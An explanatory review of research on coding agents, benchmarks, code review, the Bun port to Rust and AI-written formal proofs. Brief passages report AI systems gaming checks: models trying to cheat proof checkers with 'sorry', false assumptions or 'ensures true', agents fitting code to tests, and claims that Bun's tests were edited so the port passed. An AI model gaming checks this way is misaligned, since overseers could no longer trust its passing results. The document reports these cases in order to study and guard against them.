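The paper contradicts itself about self-review. In the introduction, Patel and colleagues write that popular code-review tools don't raise the foresight resolve rate, and they attribute Opus 5's gain of 11.32 percentage points to the prompt. But in their results table, self-review raised the rate for all three models and produced the 11.32-point gain, while the prompt alone added 8.02 points. The table is more likely to be right, because the later discussion of the results matches it.

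Every remedy reduced the number of completed tasks. With self-review, Opus 5 avoided the later defect in 24 more cases but completed 20 fewer original tasks, and Sol avoided it in 12 more cases but completed 31 fewer tasks. Sonnet 5 avoided it in only three more cases, which could easily be chance. The prompt worked much better for Sol, which avoided the defect in 28 more cases and completed only 4 fewer tasks, but it made Sonnet worse on both counts. The Claude models had a spending limit of five dollars per task and Sol had none, so Sonnet may have run out of budget while looking for unstated cases.

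A case from aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, shows how extra care can go wrong. The task was to stop cancelled requests from releasing a connection too early. The human programmer's fix blurred the distinction between closing a connection and releasing it for reuse, which a later pull request restored. Opus 5 made the same mistake without the longer prompt. With the prompt, it foresaw the problem but also made extra clean-up changes that failed the original task's tests.

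Completing fewer tasks may still be worthwhile. With good tests, a failed task shows up at once, whereas the latent defects in Foresight-SWE had a median of 88 days between the two pull requests. A project without such tests could replace one hidden defect with another.

### Why these results don't show that humans do better

The programmers who wrote the original changes would score zero on Foresight-SWE, because a pair enters the benchmark only if their code fails the later test. Every case is therefore one that human authors and reviewers missed. An agent that avoids a quarter of the defects scores higher than the programmers whose work it repeats, but the comparison is unfair to them because the benchmark leaves out every defect they foresaw.

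A benchmark built only from tasks that programmers got wrong can't show how an agent compares with them. Suppose that 100 programming tasks each hide one trap, that programmers avoid 90 of the traps, and that the benchmark consists of the other 10 tasks. An agent that avoids 2 of those 10 traps scores 20%. It might also avoid 88 of the other 90, which would match the programmers' total, or only 50, which would make it far worse than they are. To compare agents with humans, researchers would need a sample of tasks chosen without regard to who had failed at them before.

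The benchmark also doesn't penalise needless defensive code, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that surrounds every line with checks may pass the later test by accident and make the code harder to maintain. An agent might also avoid the recorded defect but introduce a new one that neither set of tests detects, and the benchmark would count this as a success. It can't include defects that nobody has found, either.

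The models may have seen these public projects in training, which further complicates the results. Patel and colleagues argue that memorisation can't explain the low scores, because a model that remembered the later repair would score higher. This is only partly convincing, because a model that remembered the original change might reproduce its defect, and the low score would then be weak evidence about its ability to foresee defects in unfamiliar code.

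Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, tested whether agents write insecure code in situations where humans had done so. They took 105 tasks from 41 projects in C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. To find when a human introduced each flaw, they used the SZZ algorithm to suggest a commit, then ran a *proof of vulnerability*, a program that confirms the flaw is present, on the code before and after it. The agent started from the version just before that commit, with a task description that didn't mention security.

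Chen and colleagues first checked whether the agent's code behaved like the human version in the project's tests. They then classed the code that did as vulnerable if it contained the original flaw, suspicious if an automatic scanner flagged a new risk, and secure otherwise. The best combination, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks. The remaining 76.2% includes code that didn't work and code that was only suspicious, so it isn't a vulnerability rate. Chen and colleagues designed the benchmark to make comparisons with humans fairer, but the human code contains the flaw in every case, so the results can't show whether agents write more vulnerabilities than people do. The results are also limited to models from 2025.

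### Agents told to look for bugs

Agents in Foresight-SWE had another job to do. Other benchmarks give them no task except finding and repairing bugs, which should make noticing easier.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Active-SWE*, collected bugs that open-source projects had fixed and hid the bug reports from coding agents. An agent received the old code, a list of exactly the files that the real repair had changed, and a general instruction to find and repair serious bugs. Even with this help, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed the tests for the recorded bugs in only 20.0% of 400 tasks. On a smaller set of tasks, it succeeded 26% of the time without the bug report and 59% with it.

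The model GLM-5.2 did worse when Li and colleagues gave it more files to review. Its success rate fell from 15.0% with the original list of files to 10.0% with twenty extra files and 2.5% with the whole project. Splitting up the work helped a little. In two projects with ten recorded bugs each, GLM-5.2 repaired none when it reviewed the whole project at once. When it reviewed a couple of files at a time, it repaired two bugs in one project and one in the other. On SWE-Sweep, a benchmark by Lieret and colleagues that also withholds bug reports, the best result was 9.5%, according to Patel and colleagues.

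Some bugs are hard to see in the code and appear only when somebody uses the program. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 of these from open-source web applications for *SWEeper-Bench*, a different benchmark from SWE-Sweep. They gave agents the running application, a browser and a one-sentence request that named a product area, such as board sharing in the planning tool Focalboard. The best of 15 agents, Grok 4.6 in Cursor, repaired the bug in 59.0% of tasks.

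In the Focalboard bug, a board that one user shares with another never appears in the second user's sidebar. Seeing the bug takes nine steps and two user accounts. Yao and colleagues examined four agents that all reached the empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 treated it as a bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra kept looking for other bugs. Claude Opus 5 concluded that the sidebar was supposed to be empty, because the project's existing tests specified no change there.

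On average, agents reached the faulty feature in 75.4% of attempts but identified the faulty behaviour in only 50.0%. They found the cause in 43.8% and passed the test for the repair in 41.0%, so they usually repaired the bugs they recognised. Agents also rarely tried the application as a user would unless the prompt told them to. When Yao and colleagues removed that instruction, GLM 5.3 opened the browser in only 6 of 200 tasks, and its success rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5%. Three models improved when their time limit rose from 20 to 40 minutes but not when it rose further, in a test of only 40 tasks.

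Three of the research teams tested some models both with and without a description of the bug. The averages below cover only those models.

| Study | Models tested both ways | Success with a description | Success without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 5 | 91% | 20% |
| Yao and colleagues | 5 | 96% | 44% |
| Li and colleagues | 3 | 58% | 22% |

All three studies found a large gap, despite using different projects, models and scoring methods. The comparisons by Yao and colleagues and by Li and colleagues are better controlled than the one in Foresight-SWE, because the agents faced the same bugs in the same code both times and only the prompt changed.

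Li and colleagues probably found a lower success rate with a description because they used reports from real projects, which can be vague or incomplete, while Yao and colleagues wrote detailed prompts that set out the bug and the expected behaviour. A success rate above 90% may therefore be typical only when somebody has already worked out what is wrong and described it clearly. For the shop's refund mistake, a clear report would say that students get back the full price when they paid 90% of it. A customer's complaint that refunds look strange would give an agent much less information.

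### Why low precision doesn't mean false alarms

An agent that searches a project will report bugs that nobody has recorded, and a benchmark needs some way of scoring them. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, took 20 projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that were already in the code and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then asked agents to find bugs in the January versions and compared the agents' reports with this list, using two measures:

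recall = listed bugs that the agent reported ÷ all listed bugs

precision = reports that match a listed bug ÷ all the agent's reports

When an agent received a whole project at once, it stopped after a handful of reports and found less than 1% of the listed bugs. Paina and colleagues therefore divided the projects into 740 small groups of files and had the agent examine each group in a separate session. This raised recall about tenfold. The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol at a high effort setting, found 20.8% of the listed bugs, at a cost of 1,185 dollars. It made 8,285 reports, and 6.7% of them matched the list. No configuration had a precision above 8.1%. (A hand check of 100 listed bugs rejected 12, so even a perfect searcher would fall short of 100% recall.)

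At a precision of 7%, some of the 93% of reports counted as misses may still describe real bugs, because a report counts as a hit only if the maintainers fixed that bug within 18 months. For example, the maintainers may never fix a shop's miscalculated discount on an empty basket if no customer ever checks out with one. Paina and colleagues estimated, from how quickly the maintainers were fixing bugs, that a searcher that found exactly the bugs the maintainers would fix over five to ten years would have a measured precision of only 26% to 47%.

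To find out how many reports described real bugs, the team had other language models judge 900 of them. The judges had to write a demonstration that triggered the bug, and a second pair of models settled disagreements when it could. The judges confirmed 96% of the reports that matched the list and 84% of those that didn't. At those rates, if 1,000 reports had a precision of 7%, only 70 would match the list, but about 850 would be real bugs and 150 would be false alarms.

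The 85% figure is less certain than it looks, partly because it excludes reports on which the judges reached no conclusion. When the researchers graded 180 reports by hand, they and the judges both reached a conclusion on only 131, and agreed on 93% of those. The share of valid reports also varied by model, from 64–73% for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 to 89–95% for the others. Still, most of the reports probably describe real bugs. In a smaller study by Li and colleagues, human experts also confirmed that agents had found real bugs outside the recorded list, and only about a tenth of GPT-5.5's confirmed bugs were on it.

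Not every real bug is worth fixing. Paina and colleagues estimate that at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs the agents reported would remain unfixed for at least ten years. Some of these may be important bugs that the maintainers don't know about or haven't had time to fix. But a team that receives 8,000 mostly correct reports still has to decide which ones matter, and precision against the list roughly indicates how much sorting that takes.

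The agents also found a different mix of bugs than maintainers fix. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' reports and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing code for a kind of input that the program should support made up 7.7% of the reports and 18.0% of the fixes. Bugs that appear only in a particular environment, like the pytest failure with conda, made up 4.7% of the reports and 10.8% of the fixes. This is probably partly because agents mostly read code, while maintainers hear from people who run the program on many different machines. An agent can find a mistake in a formula by reading the code, but nothing in pytest's new code showed that conda lacked the marker file.

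Models tend to find the same bugs, which limits the benefit of using a second one. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and compared its findings with those of other models. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a listed bug that Luna had reported in every run, but only a 5% chance of finding one that Luna had missed in every run.

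## What tests and code review can establish

When a coding agent misses a defect, a test or a reviewer has to catch it before the merge. Tests and reviewers catch many defects, but a passing test suite proves less than people tend to assume, and reviewers now have far more changes to check than they used to.

### What a passing test shows

The online shop gives its discount only to people with a valid student card. This function compares the card's expiry date with the current month, and its author has written three tests for it:

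```python
def card_valid(exp_year, exp_month, year, month):
    return exp_year >= year and exp_month >= month

assert card_valid(2026, 9, 2026, 6)       # expires this September
assert not card_valid(2026, 3, 2026, 6)   # expired in March
assert not card_valid(2025, 6, 2026, 6)   # expired last year
```

All three tests pass. Then, in June 2026, a student shows a card that expires in January 2027:

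```python
assert card_valid(2027, 1, 2026, 6)       # fails
```

The shop refuses her the discount because the function compares the months even when the years alone determine the result, and January comes before June.

The function has only one line, and the first test runs it, so these tests have full *coverage*, the usual measure of how much of a program its tests run. Over a ten-year span there are 14,400 ways to pair an expiry month with a current month. The function returns the wrong answer for 2,970 of them, about a fifth, so three tests chosen at random would miss the fault half the time.

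A passing test shows that the program gave the expected result for that input, on that machine, on that occasion. Random inputs support a broader claim. If a program gives the right answer for all 3,000 random inputs, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 0.1% of inputs drawn the same way (3 divided by the number of tests). That limit may not hold for real customers, whose inputs aren't random, and someone has to know the right answer for each test. *Fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, doesn't require knowing the right answers because it looks mainly for crashes, so it would miss an online shop's program rejecting a valid card.

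### When one model writes the code and the tests

Suppose the agent that wrote the shop's faulty refund function also writes its test:

```python
def refund(item):
    return item.full_price                       # the student paid 90% of this

def test_refund():
    assert refund(jacket) == jacket.full_price   # passes
```

The test passes because it contains the same misreading as the code. It also makes the fault harder to remove, because a programmer who later corrects the refund will see the test fail and may conclude that the correction was the mistake.

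It helps to have someone other than the agent write the tests. Suppose the agent misreads 5% of requests, close to the error rate for agents' statements about requirements in the study described earlier. If the agent writes the tests from the same reading, nearly all of those mistakes will pass. If a separate tester independently misreads 5% of requests, both will be wrong in only 0.25% of cases. Real testers are less independent than that, because a vague request can mislead everyone who reads it. A second model may not add much independence either, because different models often miss the same bugs.

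Agents also tend to rerun the tests and edit the code until everything passes. This is a sensible way to work, but it makes passing weaker evidence that the code is right, because the agent has fitted the code to those particular tests. Tests the agent hasn't seen would provide better evidence.

### Tests that fail correct code

Benchmarks for coding agents use hidden tests, and audits show that these tests can also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known such benchmark, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a problem, and it passes if its change satisfies the tests from the project's own fix and keeps older features working. Experienced engineers had already screened the problems for unfair tests.

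OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required an implementation detail that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests for the code checker pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed before the tests checked its code's behavior.

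In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, a change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate problems in one function. The benchmark's description included only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

The 59.4% applies to problems that a model often failed, where bad tests should be most common. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, before counting any faults in the other 362. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, estimated that only 5% to 10% of problems are flawed.

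GPT-5.2 passed the unfair tests for 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from a later version of the software. All the models OpenAI probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. Passing the tests for such a problem may reflect memory more than skill.

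OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some had over-strict tests or omitted requirements from the description, so correct code could fail. Others had tests that checked too little, which let incomplete code pass. A score on such a benchmark could therefore be too high or too low, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

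OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has some interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures. But the pylint and SymPy examples are easy to check, and the audits also counted problems that make models look better than they are.

These faults arise because developers usually write tests to check one particular repair, and nobody involved expects to use them to judge every other possible solution. An agent working on the shop's code will face the same problem. If its correct change fails an over-strict test, the agent may alter good code until the test passes.

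### What maintainers think of code that passes

Maintainers look for more than passing tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes addressing 95 problems and said whether they would merge each one, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

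METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated test score. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

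Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. In others, the maintainer judged that the change didn't solve the problem or broke something else, faults that tests are supposed to catch. Maintainers accepted only a few more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus's rejected changes passed the tests and were rejected only for code quality.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as a human contributor normally can. However, METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

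METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often tests reject good work, but they counted different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted changes that failed the tests but deserved to pass. METR's count therefore leaves out changes that failed an unfair test but were also wrong. METR's sample was also small. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem.

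The 68% also matters for human review, because maintainers of the same projects had once approved all of these changes, and a later reviewer turned down about a third of them. The age of the problems and the absence of the usual automatic checks may partly explain this. Even so, one person's approval looks like a noisy measurement, since another competent reviewer could easily have decided differently.

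### The Bun port

The case of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, tests how far developers can rely on an existing test suite for a change that nobody could read in full. Bun's command-line program has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code depends on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so had repeatedly caused crashes and memory leaks. In safe Rust, the compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

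*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so he was reporting on his employer's product. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5 and supervised up to 64 copies of it at a time. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

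Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust, then tried it on three files. Claude then translated the rest of the 1,448 files, while two other copies of the model reviewed each change. None of the code worked at the end of this stage. More rounds of work got it to compile, then start, then run tests. Two days after the first full run of the automatic checks, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms.

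The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, which would have taken a reviewer a working year to read at 500 lines an hour. The test suite replaced most of that review. This was possible because Bun's programmers had written the suite in TypeScript and it tests Bun from the outside, so the same tests ran on both versions. Willison calls this "a crucial enabling factor", because it let the suite serve as a definition of what Bun should do. The tests also predated the translation, which largely avoids the problem of a model checking its own work. On one Linux system, they made almost 1.39 million individual checks.

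Even a suite of this size has gaps. Sumner's team ran it on every change to the Zig version, which still had the memory faults that prompted the port. Rust's compiler catches many of these faults by rejecting forbidden patterns wherever they appear, which tests can't do. But about 4% of the new code is in sections marked `unsafe`, where the compiler relaxes some of its rules.

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions from the port, all of them fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig's `assert` always runs the expression inside it. Rust's `debug_assert!` skips the expression in release builds, so any work done there silently disappears. Python has a similar trap:

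```python
assert mark_refunded(order)
```

This line normally marks the order as refunded and checks that this succeeded. If the shop starts Python with the option that removes assertions, the line does nothing, and the customer can claim the refund twice. The two versions of a line like this look so alike that a reviewer comparing them could easily approve the translation.

Nineteen is a small number for a change of this size, but it covers only the faults found before most users got the new version, which had its first stable release on 20 August (Bun, 2026). Later totals don't help much. Version 1.4.3 fixed 166 issues, for example, but that total doesn't separate old faults from those the port introduced.

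According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, some critics also pointed to tests that had changed in ways that let the Rust version pass, and users were reporting faults absent from the Zig version. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Both accounts could be true, because tests can be edited without being skipped or deleted. An edit might be harmless, for example if the test expected the exact wording of an old error message, or it might hide a fault.

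Bun's team has since added checks from outside its own suite. Bun imitates Node.js, an older and more widely used program, and version 1.4 passes 1,517 of Node's tests that version 1.3 did not, though it still fails others. Sumner (2026) reports in *Bun v1.4.3* that a new feature that checks TypeScript programs for type errors passes all 51,210 checks in TypeScript's official suite, but adds that these "aren't enough" for something so complex. His team also deliberately misconfigured 72 well-known projects and compared Bun's error messages with those from the official checker, including the line and column of each error.

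This is *differential testing*, which means running two programs on the same input and looking for differences. It works well for ports because the old program supplies the right answers, at least where it was right. The shop's student discount has no older version to compare with.

### How much a reviewer can read

Few projects have tests like Bun's, and most rely more on people reading the changes. In a study separate from the Cursor comparison, He and colleagues (July 2026) looked at 802 programmers and found that pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline, while merge and revert rates stayed flat.

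Doubling the number of changes can affect a review queue far more than it seems. Suppose one reviewer at the shop can handle 20 pull requests in an eight-hour day, at an average of 24 minutes each. If requests arrive at random and review times vary, a standard formula for queues gives:

average days from submission to decision = 1 ÷ (daily capacity − daily arrivals)

A reviewer who averages 24 minutes per review can handle 20 requests in an eight-hour day. With 16 arrivals a day, a decision takes two hours on average. With 18 it takes four hours, and with 19 a full working day. If arrivals rise to 2.09 times the original 16, or about 33 a day, the queue grows by 13 requests a day. The reviewer can then keep up only by cutting the average review to about 14 minutes or by letting some changes through unread.

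Bun's own queue grew much faster. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, a net increase of about 67 a day. At ten minutes per pull request, the team would have needed another 11 hours of review every day to keep the queue from growing. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, later counted more than 5,000 open pull requests of all kinds. Both writers are critics of the port, and maintainers can probably close many of these pull requests after a glance. A long queue is also at least safer than careless merging, because an open pull request does no harm to users.

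A flat revert rate makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, at least one bad enough that people would soon notice and undo the changes. But the rate is a share of merges, so doubling the merges at the same rate still doubles the reverts to handle. The rate also depends on how well people look for defects. If 10% of changes contain a defect and people find and revert half of those, the revert rate is 5%. If hurried reviewing lets the defect rate rise to 15% and people catch only a third, the revert rate is still 5%.

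Programmers also repair many faults without a revert, and Kraishan acknowledges that his count of reverts misses faulty code that somebody quietly rewrites. Some defects appear only after a study has ended. In Foresight-SWE, the median gap between the faulty change and its repair was 88 days, so a 90-day follow-up would have missed nearly half of the repairs.

A flat merge rate is even harder to interpret, because it could result from reviewers examining twice as many changes with the same care or from reviewers starting to skim.

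Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026), whose work MIT Sloan summarised, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. A bottleneck in review could explain this gap, but so could many small changes that were never going to add up to a release. The two figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Reviewers also spread their effort unevenly. In Kraishan's data, pull requests from Copilot received an average of 3.6 human reviews, while those from Claude Code, which were much larger, waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first. Only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests had review records. Many of the others may have been merged without a formal review, which would make Codex's low revert rate even weaker evidence of good code.

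### Whether reviewers notice what is wrong

Giving reviewers more time would help only if they used it to look for faults. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves and to check its work less. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, describes research from other fields in which people given automated advice accepted wrong suggestions and overlooked problems the system hadn't mentioned. A reviewer of the shop's code might approve a needless second copy of the discount calculation, or fail to notice that the code doesn't handle refunds.

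Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, adds that programmers usually can't change a code base successfully without understanding it. Writing code therefore forces some understanding, while approving an agent's change requires none. People are also poor judges of what they understand. In one experiment, students overestimated how well they could explain how a sewing machine or a can opener works, and reviewers may well overestimate their understanding of a pricing function they have just skimmed.

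There is less direct evidence from code review. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) describes a class at Carnegie Mellon University in which Christian Kästner asked his students to repair a security hole in an AI agent. Their coding assistant proposed a confident, elaborate fix that didn't work at all, and about 80% of the students lost marks because they believed it. But Kästner had no comparison group, and the students might have accepted an equally confident fix from a classmate.

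Programmers who distrust AI-written code don't always check it. In Sonar's survey, 96% of programmers didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. People usually overstate how careful they are, so the true share could be lower.

### AI reviewers

When there is too much code for people to read, models can review it. On the Bun port, Sumner gave each reviewing copy of Claude only the changed lines, without the author's reasoning, and told it to assume they were wrong. He had noticed that models tend to defend code they have just written.

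One of these reviewers caught a memory fault. The code called a library to close a connection and immediately freed the connection's memory, but the library doesn't close the connection until a moment later. The library would then have used memory that was already freed, and freed it a second time. The code compiled and looked reasonable, and a tired human reviewer could easily have approved it.

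Sumner gives several examples of this kind, but the only count of what the reviewers missed is the 19 regressions that got past both them and the tests. Without a fuller count, nobody can tell how reliable a reviewer's approval is. A better trial would run the reviewer on old changes whose defects are now known, as Anthropic has done with its own. Results from other settings are mixed. In Foresight-SWE, self-review helped Claude Opus 5 avoid more latent defects but also made it fail more of the original tasks.

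The SWE-bench Pro audit offers an unusual direct comparison between AI and human reviewers, though they judged benchmark tasks rather than pull requests. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In one review, agents examined the code, ran the tests and studied earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task separately. The agent-assisted review classified 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers classified 249 as broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither could catch faulty tasks that the filter missed.

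The engineers and the agent-assisted review disagreed most about tests that check too little. According to OpenAI, the engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in only 4.1%. The engineers may have been too strict in some cases. But if the agents were wrong, they were weakest at noticing what a test suite leaves out, which is what a reviewer most needs to catch when a project's tests pass.

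## Proving that machine-written code meets its specification

Tests check a program on only some of its possible inputs. *Formal verification* covers all of them by proving mathematically that the program meets its specification. These proofs used to take so much expert labour that hardly anyone wrote them for ordinary software. Models can now write many of them in minutes, so the hard part is increasingly writing the right specification.

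### What a proof consists of

Formal verification needs a specification in a formal language, a program, a proof that the program meets the specification, and a *checker*, which is software that accepts or rejects the proof. For the shop's check of student cards, the specification could be one line:

card is valid = (12 × expiry year + expiry month ≥ 12 × current year + current month)

This counts in months, so January 2027 correctly comes after June 2026. A proof has to show that the program gives the correct answer for every pair of dates. The shop's faulty function doesn't, so no valid proof exists and the checker would reject any attempt.

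Most recent work with models uses one of three tools. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. Both use an automatic solver to check claims about a program, and the programmer adds hints where the solver cannot prove a claim. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a small program, the *kernel*, checks every step of a fully spelled-out proof. Rocq, an older proof assistant, works similarly.

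### A sorting function that loses the list

Suppose the shop wants to list its prices from lowest to highest, and somebody specifies only that the output must be in order. In Dafny, a method (a kind of function) with that specification could look like this:

```dafny
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
{
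  output := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is a *postcondition*, a statement that must hold when the method finishes. It requires that no item be greater than a later one. The method ignores the prices and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two items in the wrong order, so the postcondition holds and Dafny accepts the method. The proof is correct even though the shop's page shows no prices.

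Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't fix this, because the method could turn 30, 10, 20 into 0, 0, 0. If every output item must also come from the input, it could still return 10, 10, 10. The output has to contain the same items, each the same number of times:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

A multiset ignores order but counts repeats. With this line added, the only acceptable answer for 30, 10, 20 is 10, 20, 30, and Dafny rejects the method that returns an empty list.

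A method that really sorts could insert the prices one at a time into their places in a growing list. To prove this works, the programmer supplies a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true every time the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that after *k* steps, the growing list is in order and contains exactly the first *k* prices. This is true at the start, when *k* is 0 and the list is empty. If it is true after *k* steps, then inserting the next price just before the first larger one keeps the list in order and adds only that price, so it is true after *k* + 1 steps. After the last step, the list is therefore in order and contains all the prices, however many there are, as the two postconditions require.

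People no longer need to read the sorting code to know that it meets the two postconditions. The difficulty has moved to the specification, because someone still has to decide whether those two lines describe what the shop wants. If the shop sorts whole orders by price, for example, it may want equally priced orders to stay in order of arrival, and neither line requires that.

### Why an unreliable model can write the proof

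A model can write a persuasive but wrong proof, just as it can write persuasive but wrong code. But the checker tests each proof against fixed rules, so a wrong proof only wastes time. A model that fails 99 times out of 100 can still produce a valid proof, and the checker will identify it. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) says that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, rely on this to use AI provers on cryptographic code in production.

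Formal verification works only if the model can't change what the checker checks. In Lean, a model can write `sorry`, which marks a proof as unfinished but lets the work continue. In Verus, it can assume something false, which makes anything provable, or replace a postcondition with `ensures true`. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) caught models trying to cheat and wrote scripts to reject such attempts.

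The checker also has to be correct. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists several kernels (proof checkers) written by different people in different programming languages. A second kernel can therefore re-check a proof, which is a sensible precaution. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a bug that let a bogus proof of the theorem appear to pass in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Verus users have to trust more components. According to notes on a talk by Shan Lu, *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, a Verus result depends on the verifier, its solver and the Rust compiler, as well as on the specification.

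### Error messages and repeated attempts

Models rarely write a long proof correctly on the first try, so researchers run them in a loop. Bursuc and colleagues gave a model a formal specification with gaps for the code and proof. The model filled them in, a script checked for cheating, and Dafny, Verus or Lean checked the result. If the check failed, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in all. For the sorting method, the checker might report that the invariant doesn't hold after an insertion, identifying the step to repair.

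A model can prove more programs correct by using error messages to repair its failed proofs than by starting over each time. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on proving 200 programs correct in Verus. The model succeeded on 20.5% of them with ten independent attempts at each, and on 48.5% with ten rounds of repair, in which it saw its previous proof and the errors.

### Results on small programs

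Bursuc and colleagues use the term *vericoding* for writing code and proof from a formal specification. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications, and most tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. The table leaves out a large set of Lean tasks with weaker specifications, which they reported separately.

| Tool | Tasks (approximate) | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
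| Dafny | 2,300 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,200 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,400 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The often-quoted figures of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the last column, so they overstate what any one model could do. Dafny was probably easiest because its ordinary integers have no size limit, while a Verus proof must also show that Rust's fixed-size numbers never overflow. The models' training in Lean had also been mainly on mathematics. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language.

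Adding a proof to existing code is easier. On DafnyBench, which tests this on 782 programs, the best success rate rose from 68% in mid-2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7% for a system that uses the verifier's feedback to repair its proofs.

VeriContest, a successor from May 2026, tests code, specification and proof separately. It contains 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust, with a median of 33 lines of code, 26 of specification and 94 of proof. On its first attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from an English description for 97.5% of the problems, but a correct specification for only 57.2%. When given the correct code and specification, it proved that the code met the specification for 13.8%. Given only the description, it got all three right for 6.8%. Xie and colleagues concluded that proof was the main bottleneck.

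Five months later it no longer was, at least on these problems. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark's programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. The agents couldn't alter the theorems or add assumptions beyond Lean's standard ones.

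The jump from 13.8% to 100% is partly due to more generous test conditions. GPT-5.5 had a single attempt, while the Opus agents had up to 40 official checks, unlimited trial runs and worked examples. But Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs, with ten attempts at each and no tools. It proved 49 of them, or 98%, compared with GPT-5.5's 48.5% on a more typical selection. Opus may have seen the published Verus proofs in training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed, so memory is unlikely to explain the main result.

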